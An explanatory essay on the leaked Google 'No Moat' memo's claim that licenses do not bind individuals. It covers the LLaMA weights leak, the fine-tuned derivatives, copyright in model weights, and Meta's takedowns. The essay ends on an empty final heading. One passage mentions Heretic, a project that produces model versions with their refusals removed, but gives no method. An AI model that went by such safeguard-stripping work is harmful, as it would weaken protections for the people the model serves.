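# "Individuals are not constrained by licenses": the leaked Google "No Moat" memo and LLaMA

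## What did the memo say about licenses, and where did it come from?

"We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI" is an internal Google document about competition in artificial intelligence. The newsletter SemiAnalysis published a leaked copy on 4 May 2023. In it, the Google engineer Luke Sernau warned colleagues that hobbyists and university labs were catching up with Google and with OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. He thought neither company had a moat, meaning a lasting advantage that keeps competitors out. The hobbyists had built much of their work on LLaMA, a language model that Facebook's owner, Meta, had licensed for research only and that somebody had leaked. Sernau addressed this in a short passage headed "Individuals are not constrained by licenses to the same degree as corporations".

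### LLaMA and its license

A language model is stored as a large file of numbers, called weights, that are set during training. Anyone who has the weights can run the model and change it. In earthli's *Simon Willison on LLMs*, the programmer Simon Willison describes one model as a 4.2-gigabyte file on his computer and adds that if you open it, "it's just numbers".

Getting the numbers in a model right is expensive, but adjusting them slightly afterwards is cheap. The usual way to do this is fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on a much smaller set of examples. LLaMA needed fine-tuning because Meta released it without training it to answer questions. It could only continue a piece of text, so someone who wanted to know about relativity had to type "Simply put, the theory of relativity is" and let LLaMA finish the sentence.

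Meta announced LLaMA on 24 February 2023, in four sizes from 7 billion to 65 billion parameters (roughly, weights). It released the code for running the model under an open-source license, which lets anyone use, change and share the code for any purpose, but it restricted access to the weights. In *Introducing LLaMA* (2023), Meta promised access "on a case-by-case basis" to academics, people in government and civil society, and industry research labs, in part, it said, to prevent misuse. Approved applicants got the weights under the *LLaMA LICENSE AGREEMENT*, which allows copying, sharing and modification "solely for your non-commercial research purposes" and rules out any commercial or production use. A person accepts the license by clicking a button or by using the software.

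### The leak and what people built on it

The arrangement lasted a week. On 3 March someone posted a torrent (a peer-to-peer download link) for the weights on the message board 4chan. Meta did not deny the leak when asked about it for Vice's *Facebook’s Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online*; a spokesperson said only that "some have tried to circumvent the approval process". Matthew Di Ferrante, a machine learning engineer interviewed for The Verge's *Meta’s powerful AI language model has leaked online*, compared the leaked files with Meta's official copy and found that they matched.

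Shawn Presser, an independent researcher who posts on GitHub as shawwn, described to a reporter how the weights spread from there. The torrent was slow, so Presser looked through the half-finished download and found the link that Meta had sent to the original leaker, which still worked. Presser told everyone about it. Meta shut the link off within two hours, but ninety minutes later a full copy was up on another host, and the announcement drew more than 140,000 views. Meta was already sending takedown notices, legal demands that websites remove the files, but Presser acted openly and was plainly not worried about the license.

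Sernau closed his memo with a timeline of what came next. On 13 March a Stanford group released Alpaca, a version of the smallest LLaMA that could follow instructions. Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues (2023) report in *Alpaca* that they had an OpenAI model write 52,000 sample instructions and answers for less than $500, then fine-tuned LLaMA on them for three hours on eight rented chips for less than $100. In a blind comparison, Alpaca won 90 times and the OpenAI model won 89 times. The five student authors were the judges, so this is thin evidence that the models were equally good, though it is better evidence of how little money it took to get something usable.

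Sernau was more excited by alpaca-lora, a project by Eric Wang from the same few days. The code in *Alpaca-LoRA* (2023) reproduces Stanford's training in under five hours on a single RTX 4090, a graphics card made for gamers. It uses low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains only a small correction to them. For a table of weights W with d rows and k columns, LoRA learns two smaller tables, B (d by r) and A (r by k), and the adapted model uses W + BA in place of W. A small r leaves very little to train or store. If W is 4,096 by 4,096, it holds about 16.8 million numbers, but with r = 8, B and A together hold 65,536, which is 256 times fewer. The resulting file, a LoRA adapter, is easy to share but does nothing without the original weights.

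Others worked on making LLaMA run on ordinary machines. Georgi Gerganov wrote a program that stores each weight in 4 bits instead of the usual 16, which shrinks the 7-billion-parameter model to about 4 gigabytes and lets a MacBook run it. Sernau dated this to 18 March, but Willison (2023) had already reported LLaMA running on a MacBook this way on 11 March.

Vicuna, from a team spread over several universities, was the derivative that impressed people most. According to LMSYS's *Vicuna* (2023), the team fine-tuned the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA on about 70,000 conversations that ChatGPT users had posted online, at a cost of around $300. They then asked GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, to grade answers to 80 questions, and Vicuna's total came to 92% of ChatGPT's. The team itself called this test "fun and non-scientific", and Sernau called the method suspect. (He also dated Vicuna to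 19 March. The team's announcement is from 30 March, a date that appears in the web address Sernau gave for it.)

The timeline lists costs of $300 for Vicuna and $100 each for two other chat models, GPT4All and Koala, but these cover only the last step of training. LMSYS put the original training of the smallest LLaMA at 82,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one chip). Stanford's fine-tuning run took 24 GPU-hours. Meta had paid for nearly all of the training, which is why the terms on which it shared the weights mattered so much.

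Not all of these people ignored those terms. Taori and colleagues prohibited commercial use of Alpaca, and their first stated reason was that LLaMA's license required it. They held back their fine-tuned weights and asked Meta for guidance on releasing them, although Sernau's timeline implies the weights were already out. The Vicuna team published its weights for non-commercial use and made its online demo subject to LLaMA's license. The two best-known derivatives therefore came from university groups that at least professed to follow the rules. Presser is a better example of an individual who took the weights and did as he liked.

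### Where the memo came from

SemiAnalysis got the text from an anonymous person who had shared it on a public Discord chat server. Patel and Ahmad (2023), in *Google "We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI"*, wrote that they had verified its authenticity and changed only the formatting and some internal links. Their names are at the top of the page, but they did not write the memo and disagreed with it. Their note describes it as the opinion of one Google employee, not of the firm. Willison (2023), in *Leaked Google document*, found the sourcing vague on the day the memo was published but thought the text looked real.

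A day later, *'We have no secret sauce'* (Love, Metz and Alba, 2023), a Bloomberg story that Fortune carried, identified the author as Sernau, a senior software engineer who had posted the document on an internal Google system in early April. An unnamed source told the reporters that colleagues had since shared it thousands of times. Sernau did not respond to them, and Google's spokesperson would not comment on the content. In July 2023, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, was asked about the memo on the podcast Decoder. He said he believed it was real, had not read it in detail and disagreed with its conclusions (Roth, *That Google memo about having 'no moat' in AI was real*). In the transcript on Podchaser, he also says "I wouldn't take it too seriously".

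It is hard to tell how much weight Sernau's view carried inside Google. Thousands of shares suggest that the memo resonated with readers, but Latent Space's *No Moat*, a podcast episode with notes from that week, repeats an unnamed chief executive's remark that Sernau did not seem to work in the AI parts of the company. That remark is gossip, but nothing in the record shows that the memo was more than a well-argued post by one engineer, and it was never Google policy.

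The memo's date is also unclear. *A senior Google engineer just referenced Warren Buffett’s decades-old economic moat theory* (Daniel, 2023), Fortune's own article, also gives early April, which fits Sernau's remark that he was writing "barely a month" after the leak. Yet the published timeline runs to 15 April, when a volunteer project called Open Assistant released a chat model. Sernau may have kept adding entries after he first posted the document, or the reporters may have got the date slightly wrong. Both Fortune articles also place the LLaMA leak in February, so their dates are not fully reliable.

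### The argument, and the passage on licenses

Sernau's argument is mostly about speed. He conceded that Google's models were still slightly better, but outsiders were doing with $100 and 13 billion parameters what Google struggled to do with $10 million and 540 billion. LoRA made the difference, because its adapters are cheap to train and can be combined. One person can teach the model to follow instructions, another can add dialogue, and a third can add tool use. A company that retrains a giant model from scratch loses these improvements. Over time, he expected a small model that thousands of people were improving to beat a large one that changed slowly, and he thought customers would not pay for a restricted product when a free one was about as good. Sernau saw Meta as the one clear winner, since outsiders were improving its design for free. He wanted Google to publish the weights of some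 of its own small models and accept the loss of control.

Within a day, two hosts on Latent Space had objected to the memo's business argument, of which the passage on licenses is a small part. One did not understand the panic, given that Google already had everyone's email, calendar and documents. The other, Alessio Fanelli, pointed out that a free model still needs expensive hardware to serve large numbers of users.

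The three-sentence passage on licenses comes under a larger heading about why competing directly with open source is "a losing proposition", so Sernau was explaining to Google why it would lose, not telling hobbyists what they were entitled to do. He admits that much of the new work was built on Meta's leaked weights. He predicts that this will change as "truly open models" improve, but says that individuals "don't have to wait" in the meantime. His two reasons are "the legal cover afforded by 'personal use'" and "the impracticality of prosecuting individuals".

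If personal use gave people legal cover, there would be nothing to prosecute, so the impracticality of prosecution matters only if the first reason is wrong. Sernau probably did not mean to choose between the two. He was an engineer describing what he saw, which was people downloading LLaMA and nobody stopping them, and either reason would explain that. But they need different evidence, because the first is a claim about what the law permits and the second is a claim about what a company will bother to enforce. "Personal use" is also Sernau's phrase, and Meta's license contains no such permission. The word "personal" appears in the license once, where it means that the licensee may not pass the license on to anybody else.

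Sernau mentioned licensing again in the timeline, writing that because people can distribute LoRA adapters separately from LLaMA, the adapters are "independent of the original license from Meta". This is a reasonable description of how the files are distributed, but a stronger claim if he meant it legally. Anyone who used an adapter also still had to obtain LLaMA's weights.

The forecast was already starting to come true in Sernau's own timeline. He recorded that on 28 March the chip company Cerebras released models it had trained from scratch, and concluded that the community was "no longer dependent on LLaMA". Open Assistant's data also worked with Pythia-12B, which gave people a fully open alternative. This is a little at odds with the passage on licenses, where most of the work still uses the leaked weights, though a substitute can exist for some time before people prefer it. Sernau saw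 the individuals' advantage as a head start, because they could work with a good model in March while companies waited for one they could lawfully sell.

Companies did have to wait. When Willison praised Vicuna on Latent Space the day the memo came out, he added that because it derived from LLaMA "you can't use it for commercial purposes yet". Travis Fischer, another guest, said much the same about building a company on any LLaMA-family model. Neither had any trouble with running the models at home. Sernau had this contrast between individuals and companies in mind, and his heading expresses it only when read in full.

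"Individuals are not constrained by licenses" is only the first half of the memo's heading, and it makes a different claim from the whole. The full heading says that licenses constrain individuals less than corporations, which can be true even if they constrain individuals a good deal. The shortened version says that licenses do not constrain individuals at all, which a single counterexample disproves. One of Meta's first takedown notices, which Vice reported within days of the leak, concerned a single user's copy of LLaMA, and that copy went offline. The shortened version also sounds more like a statement of law, as if Meta's terms applied only to companies. Sernau did not write that, and his remark that prosecuting people is impractical suggests that he did not quite believe it either.

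## Did the license bind the people who ignored it?

Sernau's first reason, that "personal use" gives individuals legal cover, depends on what Meta could lawfully stop people from doing with LLaMA. A license can be a contract, which binds the people who agree to it. It can also be permission to use something its owner has a right to withhold from everyone, in which case even people who never agreed to the license need permission. For books and software, that right is copyright. Nobody knows for certain whether Meta had a copyright in LLaMA's weights.

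Suppose four parties got hold of LLaMA in the spring of 2023. A university researcher received the weights from Meta and posted them online. A hobbyist downloaded the torrent and ran the model at home. A developer trained a LoRA adapter and published it. A company sold a product built on LLaMA.

### Who agreed to the terms?

The researcher who leaked the files had accepted the license by clicking a button. Meta's terms allowed sharing only for non-commercial research, and posting the files on 4chan is hard to describe as that, so Meta had a fair claim for breach of contract. But it would have gained little by winning. *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (Henderson and Lemley, 2025), a law-review article on whether AI companies can enforce their licenses, explains why: "IP rights operate against the world, but contracts don't." The contract does not bind anyone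 who got the files from the researcher, and a claim against the researcher is worth little if that person has no money.

The hobbyist never clicked anything. Meta's terms also counted use of the software as acceptance, so Meta could have argued that the hobbyist agreed by running the model. Henderson and Lemley complain that American courts are far too quick to enforce terms that a company has merely posted on a web page, so the argument isn't hopeless. But a person normally has to know that there are terms before agreeing to them, and a torrent user may never have seen Meta's. (Most people who went looking for LLaMA that month had presumably read that it was for researchers only, which makes ignorance a less comfortable defense than it sounds.)

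Even a valid contract might be unenforceable in the United States, because contract law is state law, and federal copyright law overrides state-law claims that are equivalent to copyright claims. Henderson and Lemley think non-commercial terms have a better chance than most, since banning free commercial use is a little like asking commercial users to pay. They expect courts that follow *ProCD v. Zeidenberg*, a 1996 ruling that upheld a ban on commercial use of a database, to enforce such terms almost without exception. The federal appeals court in New York might well refuse if the "use" consists of copying something nobody owns, so the result could depend on where Meta sued.

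Trade secret law is another possibility. Chambers' *AI & Intellectual Property 2026 Comparisons* (2026), a guide for lawyers, lists weights under trade secrets and not under copyright. That classification suits a company that keeps its weights on its own servers, but it fits LLaMA poorly because Meta had given the files to outside researchers and anyone could easily find them through several torrents, as CyberScoop reported within days of the leak. Someone had also filed a request on Meta's GitHub page to add the torrent link.

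### Does anyone own the weights?

Copyright would have let Meta enforce its terms against people who never agreed to the license. But it protects only certain kinds of work, and American courts have not settled whether model weights are one of them. As late as August 2026, *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) found no settled precedent and described copyright protection as unlikely.

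The main objection is that no human wrote the numbers. The US Copyright Office requires a person to have had "creative control" over a work and to have "actually formed" its expressive parts. In 2025, a federal appeals court confirmed in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* that a work needs a human author to be copyrighted; the applicant had named a machine as the sole author of a picture. Meta's staff chose LLaMA's training data and designed the training procedure, but the procedure set the billions of individual values. The Copyright Office compares someone who prompts an image generator to a client who gives instructions to an artist. Henderson and Lemley argue that people who train a model are at least as far from the result as that client.

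Meta could answer that choosing the data was creative, since copyright protects an original selection of other people's material. LLaMA's data came from Common Crawl (a huge scrape of the web), Wikipedia, GitHub and a few other large collections, according to *Runaway LLaMA*. That is a coarse selection, and Henderson and Lemley doubt that mostly automated scraping and filtering is creative enough. They add that a right in the dataset would not automatically extend to a model trained on it. The argument would be stronger for a small set of hand-picked examples.

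The other objection is that weights are functional. American copyright excludes procedures and methods of operation, and weights are in effect a very long procedure for turning input into output. A related rule, called merger, denies protection where an idea can be expressed in only one way, since owning the expression would mean owning the idea. Kluwer Copyright Blog's *Are AI models’ weights protected databases?* (2024) applies the European version of this rule to weights, arguing that each weight is a simple instruction that can be expressed only as a numerical value.

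This argument works better for a single weight than for a whole model. Training starts from random numbers, and a second run with a different start would produce a different file that worked about as well, so there is more than one way to express LLaMA. But chance and the training procedure determined which version Meta got, which again raises the problem of authorship for Meta.

The best argument for Meta is probably the comparison with compiled software. Courts have protected object code, the ones and zeros that a computer runs, since the early 1980s, even though no human writes it directly, just as no human writes model weights. Henderson and Lemley reply that object code is a translation of source code that a programmer wrote, whereas weights have no such original. The closest thing to one would be the training text, and people outside Meta wrote nearly all of it.

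McCabe's *Shadow Derivatives* (2026) also concludes that copyright does not cover weights, because they are functional. McCabe considers this a deliberate limit on copyright, but finds that companies still get exclusive control over what their models learn, by means such as contract. Legal scholars therefore lean fairly heavily toward the view that copyright does not cover weights, though a judge looking at a verbatim copy of an expensive product might disagree.

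European law also grants a right to people who invest heavily in making a database. This right is available only to companies and individuals based in the EU, according to the Kluwer post, but Meta sent its takedown notices in the name of its American parent, Meta Platforms, Inc.

Several rulings address whether a model copies somebody else's work, but they leave open whether Meta owns LLaMA's weights. A model could contain a whole novel and its maker could still have no copyright in the model. In November 2023 an American judge, Vince Chhabria, rejected the theory that LLaMA was an adaptation of the books it had learned from, calling it "nonsensical" in a passage that Willison quoted. In Britain, the High Court declined to treat the weights of the image generator Stable Diffusion as an infringing copy of Getty's photographs, according to AIMultiple. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative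 AI Models* (2026) finds the wording of the American statute little help in deciding whether a model copies a work.

### Is "personal use" a defense?

The hobbyist needs a defense to infringement only if Meta has a copyright, and "personal use" is not a reliable defense in either the United States or Europe.

American law has no general exemption for private copying. A court would decide whether the copying was fair use by weighing its purpose, the nature of the work, how much the person took, and the effect on the owner's market. In 1984 the Supreme Court held in *Sony v. Universal* that recording television programs at home to watch later was fair use. In 2005, in *BMG v. Gonzalez*, a federal appeals court rejected a fair use defense from a woman who had downloaded songs over a file-sharing network and said she was trying them out before buying.

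The hobbyist's case partly resembles both. Like Gonzalez, the hobbyist took complete copies from an unauthorized source. But Meta was not selling LLaMA, so it did not lose a sale when someone copied it at home, and few kinds of work are more functional. Those facts support a respectable fair-use argument, though nobody could rely on it for protection until a court had accepted it. The argument is also weaker if the hobbyist uses an ordinary BitTorrent program, which uploads pieces of a file to strangers while downloading the rest, because distributing copies is harder to defend as personal use.

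Many European countries have a private-copying exception, which sounds much closer to what Sernau described. But the EU's Court of Justice ruled in *ACI Adam* (2014) that the exception cannot cover copies made from an unlawful source. If copyright protected LLaMA's weights, a leaked torrent would be an unlawful source.

The hobbyist was probably safe because copyright probably did not cover the weights. This is a different reason from the one in the memo, and it would help a company as much as a person.

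### Does an adapter escape the license?

Sernau thought that LoRA adapters were independent of Meta's license because people could distribute them without LLaMA. The arithmetic partly supports this. With r = 8, the adapter's two small tables, B and A, hold 65,536 numbers, against 16.8 million in the table W that they correct. To find the correction for one entry of W, a computer multiplies each of the 8 numbers in a row of B by the matching number in a column of A and adds up the results. Neither B nor A contains a copy of W, and nobody could reconstruct W from them.

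A developer can instead add the correction to W and publish the sum, W + BA. That file has all 16.8 million entries, and anyone who also has the adapter can subtract BA to recover W, apart from rounding. The merged model is Meta's weights with small changes, so publishing it is legally much like publishing the original.

Meta would have to show that the adapter alone, B and A, is a derivative work, which under American law must be substantially similar to the original. Two video-game cases from the federal appeals court in California suggest how a court might treat that argument. In *Galoob v. Nintendo* (1992), the court allowed a device that altered how Nintendo's games played while they were running. In *Micro Star v. FormGen* (1998), it ruled against a company that sold extra levels for the shooting game Duke Nukem 3D. The level files contained none of the game's artwork, only lists of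 which pieces should appear where, but the judges regarded the new levels as unauthorized sequels.

An adapter technically resembles the level files in *FormGen* because it is separate from the original and useless without it. But the judges in that case were protecting a story, and an adapter is a table of corrections that doesn't continue one. McCabe argues that parameter updates, like the weights themselves, fall outside the law of derivative works because they are functional. Meta has since conceded some of this by contract. Under a later Llama license (CrowdStrike hosts a copy), people who modify a Llama model own their modifications as between themselves and Meta, while Meta keeps its rights in the original.

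Sernau was probably right about the adapter file, but the developer had to load W to train the adapter, and everyone who uses it has to load W again. Each load makes a copy of W, and if Meta owns W, each copy needs permission, whatever the status of the adapter's 65,536 numbers.

### Why the company still had to care

On paper, the company that sells a LLaMA product is in nearly the same position as the hobbyist. If it took the weights from the torrent, accepted no terms and copied nothing that anybody owned, Meta would have had little to sue over. (Fair use would be harder to argue for a commercial product, but that matters only if there is a copyright.)

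Lawyers advised companies as if the license held. Hummel and Talcott (2023), in *Don't Be Lazy*, warned businesses that months of work on a product could end in liability if the model's license ruled out commercial use, and gave LLaMA and Vicuna as examples. Fenwick's *LLaMA Drama* (2023) described the leak as theft and misuse of intellectual property "such as algorithms and datasets", although what leaked was the weights. Neither law firm discussed whether anyone could own weights. Cooley's *Unlocking the Weights* (2026) still told companies to confirm that a license permits fine-tuning, redistribution and downstream products before they rely on it.

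This is sensible advice even if Henderson and Lemley are right. A company can spend a lot on a lawsuit it eventually wins, and in the meantime its customers and investors will want to know whether it may sell its product. A hobbyist has no customers, and most of the difference between individuals and corporations in Sernau's heading comes from this kind of exposure rather than from copyright law.

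### What Meta enforced

Sernau's second reason was that prosecuting individuals is impractical. He evidently meant legal action of any kind, although strictly governments prosecute and companies sue. Meta did act in March 2023, mostly by contacting the websites that hosted the files. Clement Delangue, the head of the model-sharing site Hugging Face, made public the early request that Vice reported, which concerned a single user's copy.

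The largest known removal concerned llama-dl, Presser's GitHub script for downloading the weights. On 20 March, a contractor, OpSec Online, sent GitHub a notice in which Meta claimed to be "the copyright owner and/or the owner of exclusive rights" in LLaMA. The notice identified the work by name and a link to the launch announcement, without distinguishing the code from the weights. After looking at a sample of the forks (other users' copies of the repository), the contractor alleged that all or most of them infringed too. Because there were more than a hundred forks, GitHub applied the notice to the entire network of 403 repositories, including Presser's. Meta also asked GitHub to take action against the account holder.

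No judge had to decide whether Meta's copyright existed before the script came down. Removing material after a takedown notice protects a host from liability, so hosts have good reason to comply. The user can then send a counter-notice, and under GitHub's *Guide to Submitting a DMCA Counter Notice* the material goes back up after 10 to 14 days unless the copyright owner sues. A valid counter-notice from Presser would have forced Meta to test its copyright in court or let the script return.

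Presser posted a text headed as a counter-notice and dated 31 March. It begins with an instruction to draft one, apparently meant for a chatbot, and still has blanks for the sender's name and address. Legal scholars later made some of the same arguments, including merger and function. Another of its arguments is poor because it treats publicly available training data as if it were in the public domain, when most text on the web belongs to somebody. GitHub publishes the counter-notices it receives, but no completed version from Presser is known, and it is unclear whether Presser ever sent one.

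Developers had won a takedown dispute before. In 2020 the American record industry had GitHub remove youtube-dl, a program for downloading videos, and GitHub restored it after EFF, a digital-rights group, responded on the developers' behalf. The legal issue was different, since the record industry claimed that youtube-dl bypassed a digital lock. Its developers also had lawyers, which most people who forked llama-dl presumably did not.

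The takedowns did little more than make LLaMA less convenient to get. crypto.news' *Bitcoin Ordinals and IPFS leveraged by AI community to resist Facebook takedowns* describes how, in response, a pseudonymous developer built a system to share models over BitTorrent, with records on the Bitcoin blockchain, so that no single website could remove them. Meta exercised its power over individuals through corporations such as GitHub, which people no longer needed once they had the weights on a laptop.

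The record industry had also shown that suing individuals is possible. Between 2003 and 2008 it opened legal proceedings against roughly 35,000 people it accused of sharing music. Most settled, usually for a few thousand dollars, and one who fought, Jammie Thomas-Rasset, ended up owing $222,000 for 24 songs. The industry gave up the campaign without having stopped file-sharing.

Meta could have found LLaMA downloaders in much the same way, because people in a torrent can see each other's network addresses, but it had far less reason to. Nobody doubted that the record companies owned their songs, and American law let them claim damages for each one. LLaMA was one work, or perhaps four, and Meta could not be sure of owning it. Meta would also have been suing over unauthorized copying while authors were suing it for the same thing. Henderson and Lemley found no AI developer that had sued for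 damages or an injunction to enforce its model terms. They suspect that companies fear losing, and that a company that trains on other people's websites would be an awkward plaintiff. It is fair to call suing individuals impractical, but the expense was only part of the reason.

A legal notice can still make a project comply. In May 2026 Meta sent one to Heretic, a free-software project that makes versions of open-weight models with fewer refusals. Techyon's *Heretic has been served a legal notice by Meta, Inc* reports that a services provider sent the notice on Meta's behalf and that the project, led by the pseudonymous p-e-w, announced it was "recanting" its Llama derivatives. According to AI-RADAR, the project removed them from every weight repository it controlled. Neither account gives the legal ground. It may not have been copyright, because the later Llama licenses treat using or distributing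 the model as acceptance of their terms and also restrict use of the Llama name.

Heretic is close to the kind of individual Sernau had in mind, and it complied grudgingly but without a lawsuit. The project remarked that Llama trailed 168 models from 23 competitors on a public leaderboard, so giving it up may not have hurt much. It also copied its code to a German host and said it was working on ways to keep its models available without depending on any one provider.

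## What did Hacker News and other forums dispute?

Much of what programmers argued about on forums had nothing to do with licenses. On the discussion site Hacker News, the user teleforce was still citing the memo about two and a half years later, in an argument over how AI companies would make money once free models caught up. teleforce thought a company without a moat could still earn plenty by hosting a model for others, as Amazon does with the database MongoDB. istjohn objected that the quotation was old, and KeplerBoy replied that events had proved it right. A message on a Debian mailing list, *Some kind words on free software AI* (2023), welcomed the progress but warned that the memo was one person's opinion and that some tasks still needed vast amounts of computing.

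Some readers of LWN, a Linux news site, questioned the models' quality. Sernau had called the best of them "largely indistinguishable from ChatGPT". In LWN's *Comments on "Google 'We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI'"* (2023), ballombe reported getting 15 from a language model for 3×4×5, while excors found that ChatGPT answered correctly. leromarinvit tried the same question on several models from the memo. Some answered correctly, but Koala gave 3,000 and an Open Assistant model responded that the question was malformed.

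People argued about the license mostly in threads about LLaMA itself and, later, in threads about who owns a model's weights. Sernau didn't take a side in that argument, though he is easy to quote in it. In the text that Patel and Ahmad published, he notes, without criticizing the Vicuna team, that they got around OpenAI's restrictions by taking ChatGPT conversations from a sharing site. He clearly admired what the hobbyists had built, but Google could follow his advice without breaking anyone's license.

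### Was it piracy?

In a Hacker News thread about extracting models from phone apps, one commenter said that if an OpenAI employee leaked GPT-4o, it would not "magically" enter the public domain. Another argued that weights must be property because companies license them, and only property can be licensed. This is wrong because, as someone pointed out in a different thread, a license is only a permission, and a company can grant permission for something that never needed it.

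The usual reply to the charge of piracy was that Meta held no valid copyright that could be infringed. cosmojg argued this on Hacker News in 2026, citing the lack of a human author. hnfong compared the model to compiled code, and Imustaskforhelp answered that copyright depends on how much a human contributed. On LWN, in *AI from a legal perspective* (2023), kleptog doubted that language models were copyrightable everywhere and mentioned old lawsuits about phone books.

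mitthrowaway2 thought the question could go either way, and compared weights to an MP3 file. A machine makes the MP3 by compressing a recording and throwing some of it away, yet copyright clearly covers the result. The comparison is a good one, but it doesn't help Meta much. The copyright in an MP3 belongs to whoever owned the song, not to the person who ran the compression software. If LLaMA is a compressed copy of its training text, the people with a claim to it are the writers of that text.

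Other commenters denied that anyone had stolen anything. One Hacker News user recalled that Meta had given LLaMA to people who filled in a form with some basic details, so it had never been fully private. On Slashdot, under a summary of Vice's report, a reader called the release "hardly a leak", arguing that anyone now avoiding the approval process would have lied to get through it anyway. Another suspected a publicity stunt because a request to add the torrent link had sat on Meta's GitHub page for days, though it is at least as likely that nobody at Meta had noticed the request. LWN commenter oldtomas guessed that someone at Meta had arranged the leak to hurt OpenAI. There is no evidence for this, and Meta's takedown notices count against it.

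Presser (shawwn) was more candid than most of the defenders, conceding on the page for the llama-dl script that it might be illegal to knowingly use a private download link meant for someone else. But Presser thought Facebook would risk its reputation among researchers if it went after people for using what it advertised as open source. Presser cited Nvidia, which had released its image generator StyleGAN on similar non-commercial terms and never seemed to care that the website Artbreeder used it anyway. Presser also warned that anyone who started charging money for LLaMA should expect to hear from Facebook's lawyers. Sernau drew the same contrast between hobbyists and businesses about a month later.

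Meta's lack of a copyright does not quite settle the ethics. Somebody promised Meta to use the weights for research and then gave them to everyone, and a person can think it shabby to benefit from that broken promise without believing that the weights are property. A Hacker News commenter argued that someone who encourages another person to break a confidentiality agreement may share the blame, but a stranger who later finds the leaked documents online does not. Most people who downloaded LLaMA were strangers in this sense. Presser, who had no part in the original leak but knowingly made it much bigger, is harder to place. Still, if Sernau was right that Meta gained from the leak, it is hard to say how the downloaders harmed it.

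### Could Meta complain?

Presser was connected to LLaMA before the leak. In the interview that shawwn (2023) posted on GitHub, Presser mentions creating Books3, a set of copyrighted books for training language models, while helping to start EleutherAI, a group that builds open models. Meta's LLaMA paper lists Books3 among the training data. Meta had therefore used the books without asking their authors, and it later objected when Presser shared the model without permission.

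Many forum commenters thought this left Meta with nothing to complain about. One on Hacker News called it hypocritical for companies to train on data they don't own and then expect to own the weights. Another replied that the position was certainly convenient and might be wrong, but wasn't contradictory. A court could consistently decide that training on books is fair use and that copyright protects the weights, though arguing for both would be awkward. In another thread, a commenter observed that a company claiming copyright through its creative choice of data has to show that this choice survives in the finished model, while also telling authors that their books don't.

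An American court ruled on Meta's side of this dispute in *Kadrey v. Meta*. According to Knowing Machines' *Kadrey v. Meta*, the comedian Sarah Silverman and other authors alleged that Meta infringed their copyright by copying their books for training, that LLaMA was itself a derivative work of the books, and that its outputs were unlawful copies. On 25 June 2025, Judge Chhabria decided that the training was fair use on the evidence before him. The main reason, quoted in Sookman (2025), *Meta copyright AI success in recent legal battles*, was that Meta's use was "highly transformative", so the plaintiffs had to win decisively on the fourth fair-use factor, harm to the market for their books, and they had not produced the evidence to do so. Meta also won a second ruling that week, on a claim under the DMCA.

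Meta's victory applied only to thirteen authors, not to everyone whose books it had copied, and authors with better evidence of market harm might win. The ruling also left open a separate claim that Meta had distributed books to other people while downloading them by torrent. Meta had called the torrenting irrelevant, but Chhabria disagreed. In the comments on Bluestein's Hacker News post, *Judge rejects Meta's claim that torrenting is "irrelevant" in AI copyright case* (2025), bawolff sounded doubtful about the theory that Meta had helped pirate sites by lending them bandwidth.

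On Lemmy, a network of discussion forums, someone joked in response to the ruling, "I also identify as an LLM who needs training". A commenter there pointed out that a decision about training does not make it legal to pirate the books to train on. In another discussion, a user complained that governments block Sci-Hub, a site that shares research papers without permission, but not Meta's models. Someone replied that if developers had to pay for everything they trained on, only giant companies and pirates could build models, and the open ones would disappear. The complaint and the reply are more about power than copyright, and the reply is a fair warning to anyone who wants Meta punished and LLaMA kept free.

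Even if Meta wronged writers by copying their books, that does not seem to have entitled anyone to LLaMA, and downloading it did nothing to pay those writers. American courts recognize a defense called unclean hands, which applies when the plaintiff has also behaved badly, but a defendant usually has to show that the misconduct bears directly on the dispute. A hobbyist whose books Meta never copied would struggle to show that.

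The complaint is more persuasive as a demand that the same rule apply to everyone. Meta argued that its purpose in copying the books mattered and that its use of a torrent did not. A hobbyist who torrented LLaMA to build something new with it could have made the same argument. Presser was at least consistent in sharing both books and models freely, though the people who wrote the books might object.

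### Whom did the license stop?

The newsletter item *Runaway LLaMA* made a more practical complaint, that bad actors would use the leaked model while conscientious researchers obeyed the rules. Its example was Stanford, which held back Alpaca's weights during talks with Meta, although anyone on 4chan could fine-tune LLaMA in the meantime without consulting anyone.

A similar complaint came up after Meta released Llama 2 in July 2023. Its license allowed most commercial use but prohibited using the model to improve other language models. An open-source maintainer on an AI safety forum listed research that this appeared to rule out, such as having Llama 2 grade another model's answers during training, or having it label what the parts of a smaller model do if the labels would help improve that model. The maintainer expected individuals to go ahead regardless, since they had widely "flagrantly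 violated" the first license, but thought the risk was greater for any organization that Meta might want to harass. The memo's full heading draws a very similar distinction between individuals and organizations.

The complaint that the license mainly burdened the people who followed it applies to every rule, so it only works if the license achieved little in return. The license didn't stop spammers who had the torrent, but it did keep companies from selling products built on LLaMA. A reader of Hackaday's *When is open source AI not open source AI* (2023), which discusses Llama 2, wrote that "The real question is surely not what the licenses say" and cared instead about whether people could download the model. For a hobbyist, this is largely true. But cosmojg, who didn't think copyright covered weights, still expected an employer to respect a model's license because going to court is expensive.

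The restriction also gave people a reason to build replacements. On Latent Space, Willison described RedPajama, a project to recreate LLaMA's training data so that others could train a model for commercial use. The project had already released 2.7 terabytes of data, which would fit on a laptop. The software company Databricks had its employees write questions and answers for its own model, Dolly. Neither project helped Stanford in March, but cautious researchers could use what both produced without asking Meta.

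Some people thought it was a mistake to comply with the license. One Hacker News commenter found it strange that so many hackers accepted big AI companies' legal claims before any court had. Another wanted to say that Llama wasn't open source without conceding that Meta could bind people who had never agreed to its terms. They have a point, because a doubtful license gains authority when everyone treats it as valid. But a university that tested the license would risk its money, so acting on this view is harder than arguing for it on a forum.

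### How much harm did people expect?

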